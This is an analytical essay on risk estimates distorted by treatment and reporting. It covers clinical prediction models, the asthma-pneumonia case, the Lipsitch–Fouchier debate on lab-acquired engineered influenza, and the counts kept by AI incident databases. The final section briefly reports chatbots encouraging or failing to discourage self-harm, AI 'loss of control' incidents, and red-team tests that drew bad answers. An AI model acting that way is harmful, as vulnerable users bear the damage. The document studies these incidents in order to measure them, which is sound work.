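Patients can start treatment at any time, and the treatment then changes the measurements that led to it. For example, a doctor prescribes a statin for a patient's high cholesterol, and the cholesterol falls. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, deal with this by calculating the weights year by year, using each patient's latest measurements to estimate the chance of starting treatment. They then fit a *marginal structural model* to the weighted patients,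 with treatment as one of its variables, and predict untreated risk by setting treatment to "none" throughout.

They first tried the marginal structural model on simulated patients, whose true untreated risk they knew. In one simulation, half the patients were on treatment at any time, and doctors were to treat anyone whose untreated risk was above 40%. The marginal structural model put 29.2% of patients above that line. A model that ignored treatment put 2.9% there, and a model that excluded patients on treatment at the start put 14.9% there. In general, the marginal structural model was the only one that stayed accurate when sicker patients were more likely to get treatment.

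Sperrin and colleagues then used the records of 2.97 million patients in England, 5.7% of whom started a statin during the study. An ordinary model put 22.6% of patients above the treatment threshold of 10% ten-year risk, and the marginal structural model put 26.2% above it, a difference of about 107,000 people.

Statins probably don't explain all of that difference, because few patients started them and the model estimates that they cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%. The marginal structural model also corrected for patients who dropped out of the database, which the ordinary model did not. When Sperrin and colleagues checked the predictions against people who never took statins, the marginal structural model fitted much better. But those people are a selected group, like the 500 untreated patients in the invented example, so the check can't show that the model is right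 about everyone else.

A New Zealand study, *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason for caution. It used PREDICT-CVD, a collection of heart-risk assessments from 453,451 people, and estimated the effects of five changes in three ways. The first was to edit a patient's details in an ordinary prediction model, for example by changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker". The second was weighting, and the third was to take the effect from published reviews of earlier research. In the table, a figure of 0.73 means the change cuts the risk of cardiovascular disease by 27%.

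| Change | Edited details | Weighting | Published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

Weighting gave a sensible answer for smoking, but it made blood pressure drugs appear to raise the risk by 16%. Lin and colleagues call such an increase implausible and say it almost certainly reflects differences between the patients that the data didn't capture. Differences between patients also made treatment look harmful among the 1,000 invented patients, but weighting corrected for them in that example.

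Chance may also have played a part. Only the 110,250 people who came back within two years could contribute to the weighted estimates, and the 95% interval for blood pressure drugs, 0.69 to 1.62, includes the published figure.

An error of this kind can reverse the correction from treated to untreated risk. Suppose 5% of patients on blood pressure drugs have a heart attack or stroke. Dividing by the published figure of 0.73 gives an untreated risk of 6.8%, but dividing by 1.16 gives 4.3%, which is lower than the risk with the drugs. The published figures are probably closer to the truth, though Lin and colleagues warn that results from tightly controlled trials may not apply to ordinary practice. For statins, Sperrin and colleagues also found a 10% reduction, much smaller than the published 25%. They didn't account for people who stopped taking their statins, which would make the drug look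 weaker, but unrecorded reasons for treatment could have had the same effect.

*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, September 2026) shows how such an error can carry over to a second outcome. The study followed 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread. Surgeons removed the prostates of 302 of them within six months of diagnosis. The researchers modelled each man's monthly risk of the cancer spreading and his monthly risk of dying from something else, instead of using weighting. They then simulated ten copies of the group in which nobody had surgery.

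The share of men whose cancer spread within five years rose only from 6.8% to 7.4%. A model refitted to the simulated men put 11.6% of the real patients in a different risk band from the one given by a model that ignored surgery, with 7.1% moving to a higher band and 4.5% to a lower one. The refitted model was hardly any better at telling which patients were at most risk.

The simulation may understate the error from ignoring treatment, because it probably overestimates deaths from other causes. These rose from 11.7% to 14.9% because, in the original data, men who had surgery died of other causes at less than half the rate of comparable men who didn't. Prostate surgery itself is unlikely to prevent those deaths. Surgeons presumably chose fitter men, and Zugna and colleagues accept that their data on age, other illnesses and social deprivation probably didn't capture this fully. A simulated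 man who dies of something else can't go on to have his cancer spread, so the true figure for cancer without surgery may be higher than 7.4%.

It is also a figure for going without surgery, which could still include other treatment. Some of the men in Turin who kept their prostate had radiotherapy or hormone therapy, and doctors simply monitored others, so going without surgery had several versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that going without a liver transplant has only one version, although donated livers vary in quality.

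### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

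Caruana, who worked on the project, says in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so patients with both usually went straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

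The low figure for asthma was accurate as a mitigated rate. But the project wanted to use it to decide who should get hospital care, and that decision requires an unmitigated rate. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent people with asthma home, removing the care that had kept their risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could read what they had learned. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew of ways to remove it, such as retraining them without any asthma patients. The team was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method. It also made asthma look protective, but they could see the number responsible and change it by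 hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, a pattern the original team hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they hadn't yet confirmed it.

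They suggest that an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors didn't believe, so that choice is less safe than it looks. An expert who makes the term positive has to judge its size, because these records don't show how patients with asthma would do at home. Weighting could provide an estimate only if enough of these patients had received ordinary care and somebody had recorded why.

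Caruana (2022) argues that the unrepaired model is the right one for a health insurer, because the insurer covers people with asthma who receive the usual care. Measuring their risk without that care directly would require giving some patients with asthma and pneumonia less care and counting the deaths, which Caruana rules out as unethical.

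## Laboratory accident records and the risk of engineered influenza

In 2014 and 2015, scientists argued about how likely it was that an influenza virus modified in a laboratory would infect a worker there and start a pandemic. There was no confirmed case of this ever happening, and their infection records came from laboratories with strict safeguards. Medical researchers can often compare treated patients with untreated ones, but these scientists had no similar records from laboratories without those safeguards.

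The dispute grew out of experiments that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did some of this work. In January 2012, the main researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the US government paused new funding for this kind of research in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017.

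### An estimate from the infection record

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, supported the funding pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they gave an illustrative calculation of the risk, multiplying the rate at which laboratory workers become infected by the chance that one infection spreads around the world, and then by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

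The infection rate came from two sources, both covering laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of protection. One was a set of reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as dangerous. The other came from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had counted the hours people worked.

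| Step | CDC reports, per laboratory-year | NIAID record, per full-time worker-year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | 3 in 634,500 hours, or about 317 worker-years |
| Infection rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that an infection spreads globally | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Chance of starting a pandemic | 0.01–0.1% | 0.05–0.6% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 20 million–1.6 billion | 20 million–1.6 billion |
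| Expected deaths | 2,000–1.6 million | 10,000–about 10 million |

The estimates of the chance of global spread came from models. One simulation of an infected laboratory worker gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave the wider range. To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed the virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people, the same share as in past influenza pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The original article mistakenly gave lower death tolls, so the table uses the corrected ones from Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2015 *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research*.

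Expected deaths are an average over outcomes that are nearly all harmless. By the CDC figures, no pandemic would start in at least 99.9% of laboratory-years. The range of expected deaths is wide mostly because of the 60-fold uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be, which no accident record could reduce.

The two infection rates are further apart than they look because the NIAID rate is per full-time worker and the CDC rate is per laboratory. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every ten years at the NIAID rate and every 500 years at the CDC rate. The gap is partly because the CDC rate divides infections at level 3 by 2,044 laboratory-years at levels 2, 3 and 4, as nobody had published separate figures for level 3. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore described 0.2% as a minimum. If half of the laboratory-years were at level 3, the rate would be 0.4%. The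 NIAID data also go back to 1982, when safety practices may have been worse.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Four infections are consistent with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 over the same exposure, so the CDC rate could be from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons their estimate might be too high. Most of these experiments take place in laboratories with better protection than ordinary level 3, workers may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimate could also be too low for countries with weaker standards than the United States. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked others to challenge and modify the numbers, and Fouchier did so within weeks.

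### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), objected that the calculation used historical data without allowing for the safeguards in the laboratories that did this research. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, whereas ordinary level 3 laboratories use cabinets with open fronts. His staff also worked in pairs when handling animals, were vaccinated against the virus, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after a possible exposure.

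He started from the CDC reports, which he considered a better guide to current practice than older records. None of the four infections at level 3 involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be less than 1 in 70,000 person-years, a figure that counts everyone with permission to enter the laboratories. He then reduced that rate for each safeguard and multiplied it by 10, the number of people with access to his facility. The table shows how much each step lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

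| Step | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ten people instead of an average laboratory with about 34 | 3.4-fold | Number of people with access |
| Counting fewer than one viral infection instead of four infections of any kind | 4-fold | CDC reports |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | Fouchier's assumption |
| Vaccination | 3-fold | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
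| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5-fold | 80% efficacy |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100-fold | Fouchier's assumption |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | One contact at most instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 2-fold | Experiments with ferrets |

The first five steps bring the infection rate in Fouchier's laboratory to about one per million years. The other three reduce the chance of onward spread from 5–60% to at most 3 in 100,000. With all eight steps, an infection with onward spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, given that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

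Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The efficacy figures for vaccines and antiviral drugs, which come from studies of patients, account for only a 14-fold reduction. The two 100-fold steps and the tenfold step for containment and working practices together reduce the estimate by a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how effective the individual safety measures were, but he considered his figures conservative.

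He also thought the death toll was unrealistic. The 60% fatality rate is based only on laboratory-confirmed bird flu infections. People with mild infections may never see a doctor or be tested, so the true rate could be much lower. This is also a recording problem, but here the missing cases make the danger look greater.

Fouchier also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, which he said made a natural origin for the next one orders of magnitude more likely than a laboratory origin. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would have a 0.1% to 1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, compared with about 3% for nature. Nature is still the more likely source on their estimate, though perhaps only by a factor of three. The laboratory risk would add to the natural one.

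### The rejoinder

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby first disputed Fouchier's starting rate. When no infections have occurred, the rule of three sets the upper bound at 3 divided by the exposure, but Fouchier ignored the rule and used 1 instead of 3. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, the correct upper bound is 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2% he wanted to reduce.

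Even this bound is too low, because Fouchier left out the bacterial infections but kept the time people spent working with bacteria. If only a quarter of the laboratory-years involved viruses at level 3, the bound would be 0.6%. Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no evidence that laboratories working with bacteria have more accidents. They also noted that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

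They agreed that a risk assessment should make some allowance for the extra protection in Rotterdam, but they called the tenfold figure arbitrary. Any allowance would also have to cover accidents outside the laboratory. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff wrongly thought dangerous material was safe and sent it out of a high-containment laboratory. That laboratory's airtight cabinets and trained staff can't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material, who may be unvaccinated and unaware that they need antiviral drugs.

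They estimated that if a worker was vaccinated and treated promptly, infectiousness would fall five- to eightfold instead of 100-fold. They based this on clinical studies of the drug and a review of vaccine research that suggested a modest benefit at best. Also, no one could be sure before an experiment that existing vaccines and drugs would work against the virus it produced.

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets might be less dangerous to people. The experiments were supposed to help health officials recognise which natural viruses threatened people, and they would be safer but less useful for this purpose if he was right. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which three out of four ferret-adapted viruses are weakened in humans. The estimated risk would fall to a quarter of its original value, which they still considered exceptionally high, but officials who relied on the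 experiments would pick a weakened virus at least three times out of four.

They accepted that the fatality rate of bird flu was unsettled, though they saw little evidence that researchers had missed many mild cases. The disagreement about deaths is at most 60-fold, far smaller than the 40-million-fold disagreement about the chance of a pandemic.

### Counting safeguards twice

The main disagreement is over whether the recorded infection rate already reflects the effect of safeguards. Fouchier started from this rate and reduced it for each safeguard. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that workers in many of these laboratories already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infections were largely those that had occurred despite those safeguards. Reducing the rate again for the same safeguards would count their effect twice.

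The correct adjustment is the ratio of the new failure probability to the old one. If every worker in the CDC record had a vaccine and drugs as effective as those in Rotterdam, the ratio would be 1, so Fouchier's 14-fold reduction would disappear and his estimate would rise from one infection per million years to one per 70,000 years. If only half of the work in the record was done by people with an equally good vaccine, vaccination in Rotterdam would justify about a 1.9-fold reduction, not the threefold reduction he used. The CDC reports don't contain enough detail to choose between these cases.

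Ordinary level 3 laboratories don't use the airtight cabinets, so their accident record can't already include the cabinets' full benefit, and some reduction in the estimated risk is reasonable. The size of that reduction is uncertain because no one had compared infection rates with and without the cabinets.

A similar overlap affects the chance of onward spread. The simulation that gave a 10% to 20% risk already assumed that health authorities would try to contain any infection they detected, so the remaining risk came from infections they missed and containment that failed. Dividing that figure by 100 to account for quarantine therefore counts at least some of the same protection twice. The simpler models behind the rest of the range may not have this problem.

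The second disagreement is over whether Fouchier's safeguards would fail independently, as he assumed when he multiplied their effects. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both require somebody to notice the exposure. His risk reductions for drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine multiply to a factor of 50,000. If all three depended on noticing the exposure, and one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would reduce the risk only tenfold, even if they worked perfectly the other nine times. Vaccination might reduce shedding even after an unnoticed exposure, but by Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess that would add a factor of less than two.

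The risk could fall by close to a factor of 50,000 only if far fewer than one exposure in 50,000 went unnoticed. Fouchier argued that electronic monitoring and visual inspection made unnoticed exposures unlikely. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a biosafety review which found that investigators couldn't identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. We can't infer from this how often exposures would go unnoticed in Rotterdam, but it makes a rate of one in 50,000 hard to believe without evidence. An accidental shipment would be worse because it bypasses nearly every safeguard.

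If we accept the tenfold reduction for better containment and an eightfold reduction in infectiousness, but none of Fouchier's other steps, the chance of starting a pandemic falls in between the two estimates, at 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 70,000 per laboratory-year. That is 80 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and 500,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for deaths, we would expect roughly 25 to 24,000 deaths per laboratory-year. Even the eightfold reduction is generous, since it applies only if treatment starts promptly and works.

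Lipsitch and Inglesby also warned that when an event's estimated probability is extremely low, a mistake in the analysis may be more likely than the event itself. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's analysis was wrong and the low end of their own estimate was right, that possibility alone would add a risk of 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year. This is over 3,000 times the highest figure in Fouchier's range, so the overall risk would depend much more on the chance of error than on his calculation.

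In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz (2015) later compared Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the rate of about two in a thousand from the CDC statistics. Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz hadn't justified how to adjust the numbers for the safety measures in place, which he called "the key challenge in this debate". Fouchier was right that this was the key challenge, but he hadn't justified his own adjustments either.

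### What Gryphon would not estimate

The US government had meanwhile asked for an independent assessment. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which presented its results in 2016. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that the firm's client wanted an absolute measure of the risk of an accident, but that too much data was missing and they could provide only a relative one.

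They built their estimates from the ways an accident could happen, including human mistakes and equipment failures. Mistakes were the main source of risk. In their scenarios for an airborne release, for example, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Earlier assessments had concentrated on equipment and either gave no numerical estimate of human error or used one rate for every kind of mistake.

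Hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source with data directly from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For the rest, they used error rates for similar tasks in other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

Human error rates from the nuclear and aerospace industries are applied to laboratories for lack of a better reference class. A laboratory technician who ignores an alarm may resemble a reactor operator who ignores one, but the two have different training and supervision. Nuclear and aerospace companies have also studied and redesigned their procedures for decades to prevent mistakes, so their error rates may be too low for laboratories.

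A relative estimate is less sensitive to this problem. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) aimed to find how much the risk changes when researchers work with modified viruses instead of natural ones. If people spill samples twice as often as the borrowed rate suggests, they presumably do so with both kinds of virus. The error then largely cancels when one risk is divided by the other, though it wouldn't if people worked more carefully with the modified virus.

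A government can't judge from a ratio alone whether the risk is acceptable. Doubling a risk of one in a billion matters much less than doubling a risk of one in a thousand. Ritterson and Casagrande admit that without absolute numbers, the question of how much risk to accept remained open and distracted from the policy debate. But an absolute figure calculated from the borrowed error rates would be less reliable than the ratio, because errors in those rates would no longer cancel out.

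### Missing infections and missing laboratories

Later reviews have found more accidents but haven't made it much easier to calculate a rate. The most recent, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. These incidents involved 51 pathogens. Procedural mistakes by staff accounted for 69.3% of the incidents, which supports Gryphon's emphasis on human error.

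That is about 14 events a year, but we can't calculate the risk per laboratory from it without knowing how many laboratories there were and how much work they did. Ritterson and Casagrande complained in 2017 that the United States didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had. It also had no comprehensive national record of their accidents and near misses.

Even with a good count of laboratories, an average rate could be misleading, because one badly run laboratory can contribute most of the events. The average would then be too high for most laboratories and far too low for that one. The same recent review describes six documented escapes of the SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in Asia, four of them from one laboratory in China.

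The accident counts used as numerators are also incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that none of the earlier lists of events is complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, American researchers collected 4,079 reports of laboratory infections in studies between 1935 and 1978, and one of them, Pike, said only 64% of reports had been published. A count from the published literature would therefore have missed more than a third of the infections these researchers knew about, as well as all those nobody reported.

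Laboratory-acquired influenza is particularly easy to miss. *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* notes that the source of a worker's infection is hard to establish when the same pathogen is circulating outside. A technician who catches flu in January could have caught it at work or on the bus. This weakens another of Fouchier's arguments, that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release, even when laboratories had almost no containment. That record would come close to showing the rate of releases without safeguards, but only if somebody would have recognised a release. Fouchier himself says that nobody knows what caused the 1977 influenza epidemic, which some researchers attribute to a laboratory accident.

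Missing denominators also make it hard to learn which safeguards work. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. Experienced people may do most of the work, however, so these cases may not count against Fouchier's assumption that experience offers protection. To compare their risk with that of beginners, we would need to know how many hours each group spent working with pathogens.

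Better reporting would make the estimated infection rate more accurate, but it would do little to settle the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. If laboratories had recorded only a quarter of their infections, the true rate would be four times the recorded one, whereas the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 40 million. Records of near misses would help more, because they could show how often exposures go unnoticed at first and how often a safeguard fails when another already has.

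Ritterson and Casagrande recommended a national incident-reporting system that includes near misses, modelled on the one American aviation created after a crash near Washington killed 92 people in 1974. Weeks before the crash, another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident but had warned only its own pilots. Laboratories have been reluctant to share such information, partly because they lack a standard definition of what to report and because a laboratory that reports every slip may look more dangerous than one that reports nothing.

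## Public AI incident databases: what their counts measure

AI has no equivalent of the federal inspectors who make American nuclear power stations report their failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, lists the few laws that require any reports. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but nobody has to combine or publish them. A Californian law applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and it does not provide for public disclosure either. Anyone outside government who wants to count AI incidents therefore relies mostly on databases built from news stories.

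### How a story becomes an entry

People submit news articles and, less often, court filings, academic papers or social media posts to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether each submission describes an incident and whether it belongs with an existing entry. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, mostly after they came across an article by chance, so the count depends heavily on what a small group of people happened to read.

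The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles, each about one AI-related event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The OECD's monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because its software groups articles in four-day windows. An arrest in March and a trial in September can become two incidents even if they belong to the same case. The monitor also includes stories about a general pattern, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives. For example, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is a single entry for a news story about more than 300 separate cases.

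A database's total also combines very different harms. In September 2026, the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included reports of police officers using licence-plate cameras to track women and of a medical note-taking system adding false drug use to a patient's record. Using the database's total as a base rate for one kind of AI failure would be a mistake, because the total counts other kinds too.

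### Six filters between a harm and an entry

A harm has to pass six filters to reach a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The table lists each filter and some harms it is likely to keep out.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | Slow or thinly spread harm, such as a small bias in thousands of loan decisions |
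| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI played a part | Harm with an obvious human culprit or another plausible cause |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | Harm in private conversations, or where no institution keeps files |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Harm that a company or security service keeps confidential |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Harm reported only in local or non-English outlets |
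| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Near misses, if the definition requires actual harm |

It can take a long time to attribute an incident to AI. A knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024 made the news immediately, but the AI Incident Database added it only in September 2026, after prosecutors said in the indictment that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. Without that statement, the attack would probably never have counted as an AI incident.

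Mengesha and colleagues also describe a harm that nearly every filter would keep out of the databases. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. By contrast, if a chatbot says something shocking to an American user who posts it online, the incident will pass all six filters within days.

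A harm's chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones, so modest differences at each filter compound into a large one. A harm with a 90% chance at each of six filters enters the database 53% of the time, and one with a 50% chance at each enters 1.6% of the time. If both happened equally often, the first would appear 34 times as common as the second.

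### Why a count can rise

The number of entries in a year depends on three things:

*entries = amount of use × harm per use × recording probability*

If the number of entries doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists and contributors may be finding twice as large a share of the harm. Smaller increases in all three could also double the count. The OECD describes its tool as a "media discourse monitor" and notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure danger either, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

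Counts can influence the news that later counts are based on. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog claiming that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Readers of that article might be quicker to recognise and report the next deepfake, which would raise the probability that it is recorded.

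### Checking the news against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based count. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and declare their mileage every year, with penalties if they don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving car incidents, drawn from 565 media reports between July 2014 and February 2025.

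The news reports appeared a mean of 170 days after the event, so counts for recent months are too low until the late reports come in.

From January 2019, the database had zero to four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12 (0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling in perfect step). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which wasn't statistically significant.

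Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from the news-based count and once from the state's. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

*kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06*

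Some of this disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the researchers say that California had at least one collision every month. (The dates they give for the comparison span only 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Monthly counts of zero to four also vary a lot by chance, which would weaken the correlation even if journalists covered a constant share of collisions. The sources also cover slightly different events, since the database includes a few incidents outside California and some with Teslas that a human driver was supervising. The comparison shows that the news-based count was a poor guide to monthly collisions, but not that the database missed the serious crashes.

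From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the number of incidents was nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate wasn't statistically significant. If the rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. A rate calculated from news reports would also fall if reporters lost interest in minor collisions as the cars became familiar.

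The researchers suggest that experts could learn more from the entries by reading them. From the entries alone, they identified when Waymo's cars first appeared in California and when its rival Cruise arrived and withdrew. Two of these three dates matched important changes in the collision data. This is a sensible use of an incident database, although the researchers had already seen the collision data when they tried it. The entries gave them a history of how much people were using the cars, but no measure of how dangerous each mile was.

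### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a monitoring method that keeps harm and exposure apart. It works like this:

1. Write a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.
2. Estimate the total harm and the total exposure in two successive periods.
3. Grade the evidence for each estimate. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. Next come estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then ranges from experts.
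4. Abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.
5. Otherwise, compare the growth of harm with the growth of exposure.

If harm grows more slowly than use, harm per use is falling. The method labels a problem "mitigating" when use rises and harm per use falls, and "escalating" when both rise. Two other labels cover problems with shrinking use.

Crashes of self-driving cars in the United States show why the separation matters. The federal road safety agency had 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from industry figures that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per mile therefore fell by about 42%, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

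They abstained from estimating the risk of data breaches at large financial firms caused by attackers using AI. Verizon, which compiles reports of security breaches, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The count for large firms probably fell because the set of organisations sending data to Verizon changed. Nobody knew how many attacks had failed, so they had no figure for exposure either. Abstaining is more useful here than a weak estimate because it shows which data somebody would have to collect.

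### Two entries, twelve entries and four million conversations

The main worked case concerns people in the United States who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The quantity to estimate is the number of these conversations each year in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025, and estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. These estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

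That jump comes almost entirely from two of the twelve entries for 2025. Both are composite narratives, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about a review of harmful chatbot characters. Of the other ten entries, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers, and one is another composite narrative. The assessed harm grew at least 5,000-fold, while the number of entries grew sixfold and the number of individual cases grew from two to six. Under the method's rules, the search tool should abstain when either period has fewer than three matches, so it shouldn't have reported a trend here.

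The same search of the OECD's monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD's monitor therefore contained fewer distinct cases than the other database, despite being larger.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore based their main estimate on usage data. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week and multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the result by OpenAI's figure for the share of bad answers, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

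| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

This is a forward calculation like the engineers', with conversations as the demands and the share of bad answers as the failure probability. The method's label is "mitigating" because harm grew more slowly than use.

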